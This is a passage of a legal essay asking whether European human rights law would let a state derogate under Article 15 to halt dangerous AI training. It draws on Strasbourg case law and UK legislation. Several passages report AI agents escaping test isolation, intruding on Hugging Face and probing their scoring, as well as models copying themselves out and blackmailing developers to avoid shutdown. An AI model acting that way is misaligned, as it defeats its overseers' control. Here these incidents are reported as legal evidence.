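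4. *Nobody could undo it.* Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases in which people could regain control at extreme cost from cases in which they never could. When control is impossible to regain, prevention is the only remedy. But much of his framework is a plan for the recoverable cases, with measures such as cutting off networks and computing power. A court would want to know which sort of case the government expected, and the government might not be able to say.
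5. *The state must therefore act now.* This does not follow from the other four unless acting later would fail. A government might be able to intervene next year just as well, or after tests had shown that a finished model was dangerous. It might also have time to pass an ordinary law. The Court's rule that states need not wait for disaster does not settle how long before a disaster they may derogate.

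The third and fifth steps are the weakest in general, but their strength depends on how the risk is spread over time.

### A ten per cent chance in ten years

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years is 10%, and the risk is the same every month. The chance of getting through all ten years safely is 90%, so the chance of getting through any one year is the tenth root of 0.9, about 0.9895. That makes the risk in a single year about 1%. The risk in a single month, using the 120th root, is about 0.09%, or roughly one in 1,140.

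| Period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One month | 0.09% |
| Six months | 0.5% |
| One year | 1% |
| 43 months (from the British notice to the London bombings) | 3.7% |
| Ten years | 10% |

On these numbers, the danger is not close in time in any ordinary sense, since the chance of a disaster in the next month is less than 0.1%. A government could also still act next month, when the risk will be the same, and would lose only one month's protection by waiting.

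Yet a constant risk fits the wording of *A. and Others* very well, because such a catastrophe could happen at any time. If that wording sets no minimum probability, even a one-in-a-million danger would meet it. The judges did not have to set a minimum, and nobody in the case put a figure on the chance of an al-Qaeda attack. A court faced with an estimate of 0.09% a month would find it much harder to avoid deciding whether there is a minimum.

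The government could reply that the size of the harm makes up for the low probability. If the catastrophe would kill everyone in a country of ten million people, a monthly risk of 0.09% amounts to an average of almost 9,000 deaths a month, far more than terrorism has ever caused in a European state. This is a good reason to legislate and to spend heavily on prevention. It is less persuasive as a reading of Article 15, because a large enough imagined disaster would turn any probability, however small, into a permanent emergency.

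Suppose instead that the whole 10% falls in the six months after one identifiable training run ends, and that the danger passes if nothing has happened by then. The risk during those months is about 1.7% a month, some twenty times the constant rate. The danger is also much closer to being imminent in the first sense, because it has a starting date, which the company has chosen. Stopping the run would remove the entire risk while the halt lasted, but the risk would return when the run resumed unless somebody had used the time to make the system safer.

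In Case B, the testing institute's estimate of one in twenty, spread over the six months after completion, comes to about 0.85% a month, or ten times the constant rate. The weakness in the government's position is that the start of training may not be its last chance to act. The government could let the company train the model and then forbid the company to run it, or allow only tests isolated from any network. To justify stopping training before it begins, the government would need evidence that these later safeguards would probably fail. Its best evidence is the present model's escape to an outside machine during tests.

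### What a government could cite in late 2026

A real incident would carry the most weight in court. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes one from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and got out onto the open internet. Around 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents.

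A government could use this incident much as Ireland used the ambush of July 1957, as proof that a hidden danger was real. It shows that a leading company can lose track of its own systems during internal testing, before release. It also supports the claim that a disaster might come without warning, because the victim did not know what was attacking it. But no vital service failed, and ordinary security measures ended the attack. Outside investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. The Attorney General's definition of imminence required both ability and will. AI systems might not need hostile intentions to do great damage, but a judge would want stronger evidence of ability than one intrusion that its target stopped.

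The warnings from laboratory researchers concern much greater harm. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, or research into making AI systems act as people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Both men have inside knowledge of the systems, but Hubinger presented his figure as a personal view and did not tie it to any particular year or model. Without further information about timing, the figure implies a constant monthly risk of 0.09%, or somewhat more. In July, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies also called for an international capacity to control the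 pace of automated AI development. This suggests that concern is widespread among them, though a request for the means to slow down later is weak evidence that disaster is near.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that he called AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. His office gives his remarks weight in a human rights court, and he was describing behaviour that companies have already observed. But he asked for international red lines and independent verification, which take years to negotiate, and did not call for emergency powers.

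An opponent could argue from an episode in June 2026 that a government can still act after a model is finished. Perez recounts that the American government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, three days after one of them was released to the public. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages by 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had prompted the order. The order was an export-control measure and needed no state of emergency. A government could answer that withdrawing a product from customers is much easier than recovering a system that has escaped from a laboratory.

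A government's own statements can also count against it. In September 2026 the British government rejected a proposal for a legal power to shut down a malfunctioning AI model in an emergency. LBC reports that the government promised a "long-term, science-led approach" to emerging risks and said that Britain could not simply turn AI off. If it derogated over AI soon afterwards, its opponents would quote those words, as the detainees quoted the Home Secretary. Such statements did not defeat the British derogation of 2001, but the government could then point to the September 11 attacks. This time it would probably need a new incident or test result to explain its change of mind.

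This evidence would probably not have justified a derogation in late 2026. It shows that serious people fear a disaster and that AI systems have briefly escaped a company's control. It does not show that any current system could bring down a country's vital services, or when it would become too late to prevent a disaster. Case B is stronger because of the official estimate, the current model's test results and the known date of the next training run. Even so, the outside experts in that case disagree about the danger, whereas the British judges all accepted that the threat of attack was real.

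### Why climate change is not a precedent

Climate change is the obvious comparison because governments agree that it is grave and it develops over decades. In December 2020 the UN Secretary-General urged leaders to declare a state of climate emergency until their countries reached carbon neutrality. *The climate crisis and the rule of law* (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 2021) records this call and the emergency declarations by the European Parliament and the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and the United Kingdom. These declarations suspended no rights, and no state has derogated over climate change.

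That 2021 report also uses last-chance reasoning. Its draft recommendation warned that states would have to make their last attempts to tackle the crisis over the following nine years, because afterwards it might be too late. If a closing opportunity were enough to make a danger imminent, this would have allowed nine years of emergency powers, and quite possibly an extension. The report urged states to be extremely cautious about measures that might require a derogation and to try every normal measure first. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe kept that advice in the resolution it adopted.

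Few people seem to have pursued the idea further. Littlefair's *Climate threats as justifying derogations under Article 15 ECHR?* examines whether states could use Article 15 to respond to security threats caused by climate change. She concludes that this would risk reinforcing coercive, state-centred responses, and prefers an approach built on protecting individuals.

Case C has the same problem as the Secretary-General's proposal. The government's measures would last until a foreign state accepts controls on AI, just as the climate emergency would have lasted until carbon neutrality. Both would end when somebody reaches a policy goal, which might never happen, rather than when a particular danger passes. Case C also has no identifiable training run that would give the government a date. On the facts as they stand, the danger in Case C is not imminent in either sense.

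A government might hope to find more support in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), brought by an association of older Swiss women who said that their country was doing too little about global warming. The Court held that the right to private and family life entitles people to effective state protection from the serious effects of climate change on their lives and health. *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025) explains that Switzerland had not set a national budget for its emissions and had missed its own target for 2020. The judges found a violation of this right by sixteen votes to one, according to the Court's press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024).

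A state's duty to protect people from a slow catastrophe does not by itself allow it to suspend their rights. The judgment in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* concerned what the Convention demands of states in normal times. The Court required Switzerland to adopt laws, targets and a timetable for tackling climate change, and Switzerland could do all of that without suspending anybody's rights. Even if the Court one day found a similar duty to protect people from dangerous AI, a state could carry it out through licensing, inspections and safety rules that respect the limitation clauses.

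One passage of the judgment would help an AI company challenging a derogation. The Court accepted that climate change may pose existential risks for humankind in the longer term, but said that this did not change how states should settle the conflicts involved in fighting it. It said that weighing them remains a matter for democratic decision-making, supervised by the courts. The company would argue that the same applies to AI.

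The government could answer that a danger from AI, unlike climate change, can come from a single source. Greenhouse gases come from farming, transport, heating and nearly everything else, so no single measure at one site can stop the harm. The Court thought this important and contrasted it with ordinary pollution cases, in which judges can identify the source and the people exposed to it. A planned training run in a known data centre is more like a polluting factory, since one order to one company could stop it. This makes it more plausible that a particular run could create an emergency with a beginning and an end. It also makes it easier for a government to deal with the danger through an ordinary safety order.

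The evidence on AI is harder to compare with the evidence on climate change. In the Swiss case the judges relied heavily on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a body of independent experts with a rigorous process for reviewing studies and correcting errors. Similar bodies for AI are all recent, including a UN scientific panel that found, in a preliminary report published in July 2026, that AI capabilities were outpacing the understanding needed to govern them. That finding is a reason for caution, but a judge could not determine from it whether a disaster is a month or thirty years away.

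## How far the Court defers to governments

If judges cannot work out how close a disaster is, they have to decide how far to rely on a government's view. The Court uses the term "margin of appreciation" for the latitude it gives national authorities before overriding their judgment. This margin is wide in emergencies, but the Court has deferred far more on whether an emergency exists than on what a government does to people during one.

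### The margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights gave its standard account of this deference in *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), which the Irish government brought over internment and interrogation in Northern Ireland. Under paragraph 207, each state is responsible for the life of its nation, so it is for the state, in the first place, to decide whether an emergency threatens that life and how far it must go to overcome the emergency. National authorities are in "direct and continuous contact with the pressing needs of the moment", which in principle makes them better placed than an international judge to decide both questions. Article 15 therefore leaves them a wide margin of appreciation, but the Court can still rule that a state has gone too far.

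This reasoning assumes that governments know more than judges who sit in another country and may hear the case years later. It also relies on governments being answerable to their people for public safety. It does not require them to be wise or honest. In most emergencies, the ministry responsible for security also receives the police reports, so it has both the knowledge and the responsibility. In an AI emergency, the same body might not have both.

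In the Irish case the Court accepted internment without trial as strictly required. But no derogation can excuse inhuman treatment, and the Court held that the security forces had inflicted it on some detainees under interrogation by hooding them, subjecting them to loud noise, forcing them to stand against a wall and depriving them of sleep, food and drink.

The phrase "margin of appreciation" comes from French administrative law. The former Commission introduced the idea in Strasbourg in the late 1950s, when it examined a Greek complaint about British emergency rule in Cyprus and allowed the authorities some discretion. The Court did not use the phrase in *Lawless*, but it reasoned similarly. In *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), about a book for schoolchildren that the British authorities had seized, it applied the doctrine to an ordinary limitation clause. The Convention's preamble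 has mentioned the margin since 2021. If a company challenged an AI halt, the Court would therefore apply the doctrine whether or not the government had derogated.

The margin of appreciation belongs to the state as a whole. In *A. and Others* the British government complained that the House of Lords should have allowed it more latitude. The Court replied that the margin governs relations between Strasbourg and national authorities, and does not apply in the same way between a government and its own courts. If a country's highest court has found a measure not strictly required, the Court will disagree only if that court misapplied Article 15 or reached a manifestly unreasonable conclusion. A government that lost in its highest court over an AI halt would therefore be unlikely to win in Strasbourg.

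### Türkiye after the coup attempt

On the night of 15 July 2016 part of the Turkish army tried to seize power, and about 250 people died. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States. It declared a state of emergency that lasted two years and derogated from the Convention. A 2025 International Law Association report on human rights in emergencies describes some of the measures. One decree let the police hold suspects for up to 30 days without judicial review and cancelled the passports of people under investigation without a court order. The authorities closed more than 2,000 associations, trade unions, universities, schools and other bodies and confiscated their assets.

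The first leading judgments came in March 2018, while the emergency was still in force. They concerned Mehmet Hasan Altan, an economics professor who commented on politics, and Şahin Alpay, a newspaper columnist. Prosecutors accused both of links to the plotters, largely because of what they had written or said. The Court dealt briefly with whether an emergency existed, agreeing with Türkiye's Constitutional Court that the coup attempt had threatened the life of the nation. This was an easy case, because soldiers had tried to overthrow the country's institutions by force, which even Lord Hoffmann's narrow definition would cover.

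The Constitutional Court had already ruled in both men's favour on their detention, reasoning that the right to liberty would mean nothing if the authorities could detain people without strong evidence of an offence, even in an emergency. Criminal courts in Istanbul nevertheless refused to release them. The European Court of Human Rights, which had followed the Constitutional Court in accepting that there was an emergency, also followed it on the detentions and found violations of the rights to liberty and expression.

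In *Alparslan Altan v. Turkey* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found two failings in the detention of a Constitutional Court judge, and held that Turkey's derogation excused neither. Police had arrested him the day after the coup attempt. Turkish law protected him from detention unless his colleagues lifted his immunity or the police caught him in the act of committing a serious crime. The Turkish courts reasoned that anyone suspected of belonging to a criminal organisation was committing a crime continuously, and so was always caught in the act. The European Court held that this stretched the law beyond reason and removed a safeguard meant to protect judges from the government. It also found that when the authorities first detained him, they had no evidence that could support a reasonable suspicion.

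The Court reasoned similarly in *Kavala v. Turkey* (2019). The authorities detained Osman Kavala, a businessman and supporter of human rights groups, in 2017 and accused him of trying to overthrow the government through street protests in 2013 and through the coup attempt. The Court found no reasonable suspicion and held that the real purpose of his detention was to silence him. The derogation could not help the government, because the law under which it held him required strong evidence and had not changed when the emergency began, so the detention did not rest on any derogating measure.

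*Baş v. Turkey* (2020) concerned a lower-court judge. The Court again found no reasonable suspicion, and objected that he had spent more than a year in detention without appearing in person before the judges who kept extending it. It accepted that a state in an emergency cannot provide every safeguard from the first day, but said its review under the "strictly required" test must become more stringent as the emergency becomes less intense. A government therefore has the most latitude at the start of an emergency.

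The government also dismissed very large numbers of public employees. Hamit Pişkin, who worked for a public development agency in Ankara, lost his job under an emergency decree for presumed links to a terrorist organisation. In *Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020) the Court was prepared to accept a simplified dismissal procedure for employees who had clearly taken part in the coup attempt. But the labour courts had not seriously examined whether Pişkin had links to a terrorist organisation, although nothing in the decree prevented them from doing so. The Court held that the derogation could not justify the lack of a fair hearing.

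The Grand Chamber gave its main judgment on the criminal convictions in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). The government had dismissed Yalçınkaya, a teacher, by emergency decree, as a post on Strasbourg Observers recounts. The Turkish courts then convicted him of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, mainly because he had allegedly used an encrypted messaging app called ByLock. Turkish law required proof that a member had joined knowingly and willingly, but the courts treated use of the app as enough. The Grand Chamber held that this extended the crime unforeseeably and so breached Article 7, the rule against punishment without law. The emergency could not excuse the breach because states cannot derogate from Article 7. The Grand Chamber also found the trial unfair, because the Turkish courts had not properly answered Yalçınkaya's request for an independent examination of the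 ByLock data, which the intelligence service had obtained from the app's server.

In these cases, the Strasbourg judges asked whether the file contained any evidence against the person concerned, whether a real court had looked at that evidence, and whether the law covered what the person had done. They did not decide in any of them how dangerous the Gülen movement was. Judges can answer the three questions without knowing much about coups or AI. If the police in Case A detained everyone who had rented a machine in the two data centres, renting a machine would be no better evidence of a crime than using ByLock, and the severity of the attack would not make up for that.

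A violation can also continue after the Court finds it. Türkiye did not release Kavala after the 2019 judgment, and in 2022 the Grand Chamber held that Türkiye had failed to comply with that judgment.

### Judgments from 2024 to 2026

Newer judgments on Article 15 follow the same pattern. After the terrorist attacks of 2015, the French authorities used their emergency powers to confine two climate activists to their home area during a climate summit in Paris. In *Domenjoud v. France* (2024), the Court examined each man's situation separately, accepting the order against one but finding a violation in the other's case. In the Turkish case of the United Nations judge, also decided in 2024, the derogation failed because the judge had diplomatic immunity.

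A leading judgment on Ukraine's derogation would be more important, because nobody doubts that the war threatens the life of that nation. The Court had an opportunity to give one in July 2026, in *Kolesnyk and Smelnytskyy v. Ukraine*. Prosecutors had accused two former police officers of filming fortifications in Kharkiv and sending the footage to Telegram channels that Russian intelligence used. A wartime law made detention the usual measure for such offences and let judges refuse to set bail. The men spent more than two years and four months in detention before trial.

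The Court unanimously found no violation of Article 5, without mentioning Article 15. It relied on a 2024 ruling in which Ukraine's Constitutional Court read the wartime law as leaving judges free to grant bail. Automatic detention would have breached Article 5. The Court also treated the war as part of the context, especially near the front line, where the men's case was being heard. It described Russia's invasion as unprecedented in the history of the Council of Europe and a threat to Ukraine's right to exist.

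On the same day, the Court ruled against Ukraine in *Derevyanko and Tarasova v. Ukraine* (2026). Derevyanko spent more than 19 months in detention, accused of collaborating with the Russian occupiers through economic activity. This was the least serious form of the offence and was punishable by a fine. The Ukrainian courts never answered his argument that he could have fled before his arrest if he had wanted to. Even after all the witnesses had testified, the courts continued to cite a risk that he would influence them. The Court found that his detention lacked relevant and sufficient reasons. Even during a war this severe, the Ukrainian courts had to explain why they were holding him in particular.

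The Constitutional Court of Ukraine notes that these were the first judgments on whether the martial-law rules on detention are compatible with the Convention. They leave open how the Court would apply Article 15 to the war, but they show that it can make allowance for an emergency without considering a derogation. It may even do so for absolute rights. When Italy held asylum seekers in poor conditions during a sudden influx in 2011, the Grand Chamber took the authorities' difficulties into account and found no inhuman treatment.

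A Ukrainian case about blocked websites is closer to what the government wants in Case C. In *Boyarov and Others v. Ukraine*, four people complained that a 2017 presidential decree cut off their access to Russian platforms, including the social network VKontakte and the search engine Yandex. According to *ECtHR declares complaints about blocking Russian internet services in Ukraine inadmissible*, by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the Court rejected the complaints. It noted that the sanctions targeted the platforms' owners, that similar services were available, and that people could still reach the blocked ones without risking punishment. UNN relied on an account by the justice ministry, which had won the case. Ukraine could also point to its conflict with Russia and to identified groups on the platforms with about 9.5 million users, while the government in Case C would have to argue from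 near misses.

### The dispute over deference

Wallace (2020), in *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, accuses the Court of "extreme deference". He calculated that derogations lasted 1,437 days on average, almost four years, from the first emergency measures to the last. The longest, over Northern Ireland, lasted 11,025 days, about 30 years. A few very long derogations raise the average, so a typical one was probably shorter. Still, the Court has never found that an emergency it accepted had lasted too long. In 2001 it accepted that the Northern Irish emergency continued, although the UN Human Rights Committee had called the emergency provisions excessive and suggested that Britain consider withdrawing its derogation.

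Wallace also argues that close supervision matters because governments that derogate are more likely to abuse people. An official British inquiry in 1972 found that the security forces had used some or all of the interrogation techniques used in Northern Ireland in Malaya, Kenya, Cyprus, British Guiana and Aden, and the United Kingdom had derogated for each of those territories. This is a strong reason not to assume that derogating governments act in good faith, although it does not prove that derogating caused the abuse, since the violence that led to the derogations might have led to the abuse anyway.

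Alan Greene, a legal scholar whose work Wallace discusses, fears that emergency powers come to look normal, so that when a new threat arises the government considers them inadequate and asks for more. Wallace's example is how long British police could hold terrorism suspects without charge. A 1984 law allowed seven days. When the Court ruled in 1988 that holding men for more than four days without bringing them before a judge violated Article 5, the government derogated and kept the law. Parliament later extended the limit to 14 days, and then to 28 in 2006, after the government had asked for 90. The limit returned to 14 days in 2012.

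The example is mixed. From 2000 the law required a judicial authority to approve longer detention, as the Court had wanted in 1988, so the safeguard improved even though the limit became longer. An AI halt could still expand in the same way, because a government that had stopped training above one computing threshold for six months might find it easy to lower the threshold the next time.

The International Law Association also warns that courts may be more inclined to defer to the government during a crisis, when other checks on it are already weak, and that nobody may then hold it to account. In France, nobody sent the 2020 law creating the state of health emergency to the Constitutional Council for review before it took effect, and the Council ruled on constitutional questions about it only months later.

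Rytter's 2025 article *Human Rights and Judicial Review in Times of Emergency or Crisis* is the most careful defence of judicial restraint. He starts from the principle that courts review what governments do, so restraint has to be justified. He finds four justifications in an emergency: failure may be disastrous, there is little time, protecting the population is the government's first duty, and the government has more expertise in assessing threats.

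These reasons support more restraint on some questions than on others. Rytter thinks that judges should defer more about whether there is a threat than about the measures taken against it. Courts should also defer more on facts and forecasts, such as whether a milder measure would work, than on legal judgments about discrimination, arbitrariness or proportionality. He sees little reason to defer on procedure, because courts exist to ensure fair hearings. The Turkish cases fit this pattern well. Rytter is also closer to his critics than he first appears, since he warns that too much restraint can turn courts into rubber stamps.

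Rytter and Wallace disagree most about how to treat a government's claim that an emergency exists. Rytter would accept the claim unless it is arbitrary or indefensible. He quotes Baroness Hale, one of the House of Lords judges in 2004, who called unwarranted declarations of emergency "a familiar tool of tyranny" and said that courts must reject an emergency where there is patently none. He describes the Armenian derogation of 2008 as a manifest abuse of this kind, but the judges in that case said that the government had not proved its claim. A government that sincerely feared an AI disaster but had poor evidence would be fairly safe if only abuse defeats a derogation, but not if poor evidence is enough.

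The Court's record is a poor guide to how far it would defer in an AI emergency, because applicants have rarely fought hard over the facts. When they did seriously contest whether an emergency existed, Ireland (1961) and Britain (2009) won on that point, while Greece and Armenia lost. An AI company facing a halt would have the money, motive and expert witnesses to contest every point.

Strasbourg review is also slow. Pişkin lost his job in July 2016 and won his case in December 2020, so a six-month AI halt would be over long before a judgment. Some scholars have proposed letting states ask the Court for an advisory opinion before they adopt emergency measures. Wallace doubts that governments under pressure would ask for one. He adds that measures that look proportionate on paper can be applied badly, and that an early endorsement might discourage later complaints. He would rather amend Article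 15 to require domestic review procedures. In Case B, a national court could probably hear an urgent challenge in the six weeks before training begins, and its findings would carry weight in Strasbourg afterwards.

### Who knows what about AI

The judges who wrote paragraph 207 had a campaign of shootings and bombings in mind. The police and the army deal with such violence directly and collect the evidence themselves. With AI, companies hold much of the evidence, including test results, records of what a model did when monitoring failed, and plans for the next training run. Between them, OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped and traced the intrusion of July 2026.

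In Case A the government is as well placed as the Court assumes in paragraph 207. Hospitals, banks and grid operators report to it hourly, and it has to act on those reports. In Case B its knowledge is mostly second-hand, although the state's testing institute gives it some expertise. In Case C it depends on intelligence reports, which judges may be unable to see, and on the foreign companies' publications, which anyone can read.

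One response is that judges should defer even more. In Case B, three groups of outside experts disagree, and a court in Strasbourg is unlikely to know better than they do which is right. Somebody has to decide under uncertainty, and voters can remove a government that decides badly. Lord Bingham made much the same argument about terrorism when he called the existence of an emergency a "pre-eminently political judgment". Rytter's first justification also applies, since a mistaken halt would delay the company by some months, while the effects of a mistaken refusal to act might be irreversible.

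This is a good argument about who should decide how much risk a country accepts, but a weaker one about facts. Whether the present model copied itself to an outside machine and whether isolating the next one would work are factual questions, not political ones. Deferring to a government on them makes sense only if it has found out more than the judges could. Otherwise any government could gain latitude by choosing a subject that nobody understands.

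The opposite response is that judges should defer less, because the minister and the court are both outsiders who can read the same test reports and question the same specialists. The Swiss climate case showed that technical difficulty alone need not stop judges, though AI research has no review body as established as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But if strict review required a government to prove the danger fully, a company could defeat a halt by withholding its test records.

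It would probably be better for the Court to leave the government latitude on the forecast only after the government has shown its technical basis. National security cases support this. Rytter discusses *Al-Nashif v. Bulgaria* (2002), in which the authorities detained and expelled a foreigner as a security threat and kept their intelligence secret. The Court gave the executive's view significant weight, but required that an independent body be able to check whether it had a reasonable basis in the facts, with special procedures for classified material if necessary. In a 2008 case about an alleged plot to kill a cartoonist, the Danish Supreme Court similarly required the authorities to show a reasonable probability that their assessment had a factual basis. Neither case concerned Article 15, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to a derogation, which the Armenian judgment suggests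 it might do.

In Case B, the government would have to explain how its institute arrived at the 5% figure, what the tests had measured, and why it had rejected the third group's view, and it would have to let the company answer. The judges could examine in private any details that might help someone else build a dangerous system. They would have to decide only whether a reasonable government could have acted on the evidence it had, not whether the true figure was 5% or 0.5%. The proceedings should avoid the problem in *Yalçınkaya*, where the Turkish courts relied on technical data that the accused had no real chance to test.

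A government's duty to produce evidence should also depend on who holds that evidence. The former Commission counted the thinness of the Greek colonels' evidence against them because they had every official file. By the same logic, if an AI company refused to hand over its test records, a court could count the refusal in the government's favour. No Strasbourg judgment under Article 15 has done so. The argument would fail if the government had never asked for the records, or had never given itself the legal power to demand them.

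A government should need less latitude as it learns more. In Case B, the government wants inspectors on site during the six-month halt. If it then asked for another six months, it would have had half a year to study the company's systems and could no longer plead ignorance or urgency. Under the reasoning in *Baş*, judges could reasonably demand much better evidence for the extension than for the original order. In Case C, the government has already had three years to gather evidence and pass ordinary laws.

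## Whether a halt would be "strictly required"

Türkiye and the United Kingdom lost cases because their measures were not "strictly required", although the Court accepted that they faced emergencies. No judge has applied this test to an order to halt a technology. The best guide is what judges have looked for in other emergencies, usually in detention cases.

### What the judges look for

To decide whether a measure is "strictly required", judges at the European Court of Human Rights generally weigh how important the right is, what led to the emergency and how long it has lasted. They have no formula, and the 2023 case-law guide by the Court's staff lists more than a dozen considerations that they have used since 1961.

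The European Court of Human Rights asks whether ordinary law would have been enough. In *Lawless* it accepted that the Irish criminal courts could not cope with the IRA. It also found that sealing the border with Northern Ireland would have hurt the whole population more than the emergency justified. Interning about 120 people was the narrower measure, though much harsher for those people. On the same reasoning, an order that stops one training run is easier to defend than one that shuts down data centres.

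A measure must be a genuine response to the emergency and must be relevant to the person it affects. Turkish courts convicted Vedat Şorli of insulting the president on Facebook. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the government could not rely on the derogation because it had shown no link between his case and the emergency.

Safeguards matter a great deal in judging whether a measure is strictly required. In *Lawless* the Irish parliament received regular reports on the detentions and could vote to end the special powers. Detainees could also complain to a commission that included two judges, and the government had to release anyone whose release the commission recommended.

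The judges also look at whether the government kept its measures under review and relaxed them when it could. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* the Court gave Britain credit for gradually adding safeguards to internment. In *Ahmet Hüsrev Altan v. Turkey* (2021), however, lifting a restriction counted against the government. A prosecutor had restricted access to an investigation file by a general order that predated Altan's arrest, and the authorities lifted the restriction after filing the indictment, while the state of emergency was still in force. The Court concluded that the restriction was not an appropriate response to the emergency, because its timing had followed the course of the prosecution. A government that let one company resume training while a halt still bound the others would need a reason connected with the danger.

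Most of these judgments concern detention. A halt would not detain anyone, so judges would probably demand less protection for an AI company than for a person in police custody. They would still expect the company to be able to challenge the order. In *Pişkin* the Court held that an emergency decree leaves national courts free to review how officials apply it, unless its wording clearly rules this out.

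### Seven days with a lawyer, fourteen days without

Two detention cases show how much safeguards can change the result. In January 1989 police in Northern Ireland arrested Peter Brannigan and Patrick McBride on suspicion of terrorism. They held Brannigan for over six and a half days and McBride for just over four, without bringing either before a judge. The United Kingdom had made the derogation protecting its seven-day detention power a few weeks earlier.

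In *Brannigan and McBride*, the two men argued that the derogation was not a genuine response to an emergency, because the government had sent it only after losing a case in Strasbourg over the same detention power. The Court answered that British governments had thought the power necessary since 1974 and that terrorism was continuing. It found by 22 votes to 4 that the detention did not go beyond what the situation strictly required. Detainees could challenge the lawfulness of their arrest in court, and after 48 hours they had an enforceable right to see a solicitor. They could also have a relative or friend informed and see a doctor.

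The government also had a specific reason for keeping judges out of the decision to extend detention. A judge would have had to rely on secret intelligence that the suspect could not see, and might then have looked like part of the police operation. Northern Ireland had few judges, and terrorists were already trying to kill them. The Court did not say that it agreed, but it held that the government was entitled to take this view.

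In November 1992 police in south-east Turkey arrested Zeki Aksoy on suspicion of helping the PKK. They held him for at least fourteen days without access to a judge, a lawyer, a doctor or his family, and tortured him. The Turkish government argued that its police were investigating across a vast area and facing an organisation with outside support. In *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996) the Court accepted that such investigations are difficult, but not that they make it necessary to hold a suspect for fourteen days without bringing him before a judge. The government had not explained in detail why a judge could not intervene. The Court also pointed out that the isolation had left Aksoy completely at the mercy of the people holding him. The Court reached the same conclusion in later Turkish cases, including one in 2003 about an eleven-day detention.

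In Case A the government wants to hold suspects for seven days, the period the Court accepted in *Brannigan*. If it let suspects see a lawyer within two days, the Court might not reject the detention for its length alone. But the government would also have to explain why a judge could not see a suspect on the third or fourth day. Its most natural argument is that the attacker works through machines in several countries, which is close to the argument Turkey lost with. Those circumstances would slow the investigation, which is a reason for a judge to grant more time. Nobody in Case A is threatening judges. If the attack had brought down the courts' computer systems, the government might have an excuse for the first day or two, but a judge can hear a suspect without a computer.

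### Powers to stop AI in late 2026

If ministers could already order the halt under ordinary law, a derogation would be hard to defend. Few countries have given them that power. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop or when operation could resume.

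Britain has had the most public argument about this. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can already make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting health services, energy or the supply of money. The emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be "about to occur". The regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, and courts can strike them down if they breach Convention rights. The Act would fit Case A well but Case B badly, because a one-in-twenty chance of disaster some months from now is hardly "about to occur".

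The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add a narrower power. According to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill* (updated June 2026), ministers could direct regulators or regulated organisations to take "targeted and proportionate action" against imminent threats to national security. The regime would cover larger data centres. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) gives closer monitoring and separating high-risk networks as examples of what a direction might require. The power would start only when ministers made further regulations.

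Some parliamentarians wanted to go further. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) contains a clause by the Labour MP Alex Sobel giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk, and would have to report to Parliament within seven days. A company that refused to comply could face direct action, such as the closure of its premises, but could then ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation. The clause also provided for checks before a data centre could reopen. The Commons did not vote on it in June, and in September the government rejected a similar "kill switch" amendment in the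 House of Lords.

According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an AI clause of its own on 19 October, aiming to learn how AI security incidents happen so as to prevent them. Commentators disagree about its reach. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. A foreign developer could come under the Bill as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a more modest power to gather information after an incident in which people lost oversight or control of an AI agent. He says that near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all, and that the minister could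 not immediately give MPs an example of what the clause would cover. Neither account mentions a power to order a halt. MPs were still debating the Bill in late autumn.

In September, Sobel introduced the separate Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. According to Mondaq (2026), it would ban developing, deploying and operating any AI system that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around the human authorities. It would also restrict "precursors", meaning inputs that could help someone build such a system. The restriction on precursors could cover the planned training run in Case B, where nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The bill has little chance of becoming law because it is a private member's bill without government backing.

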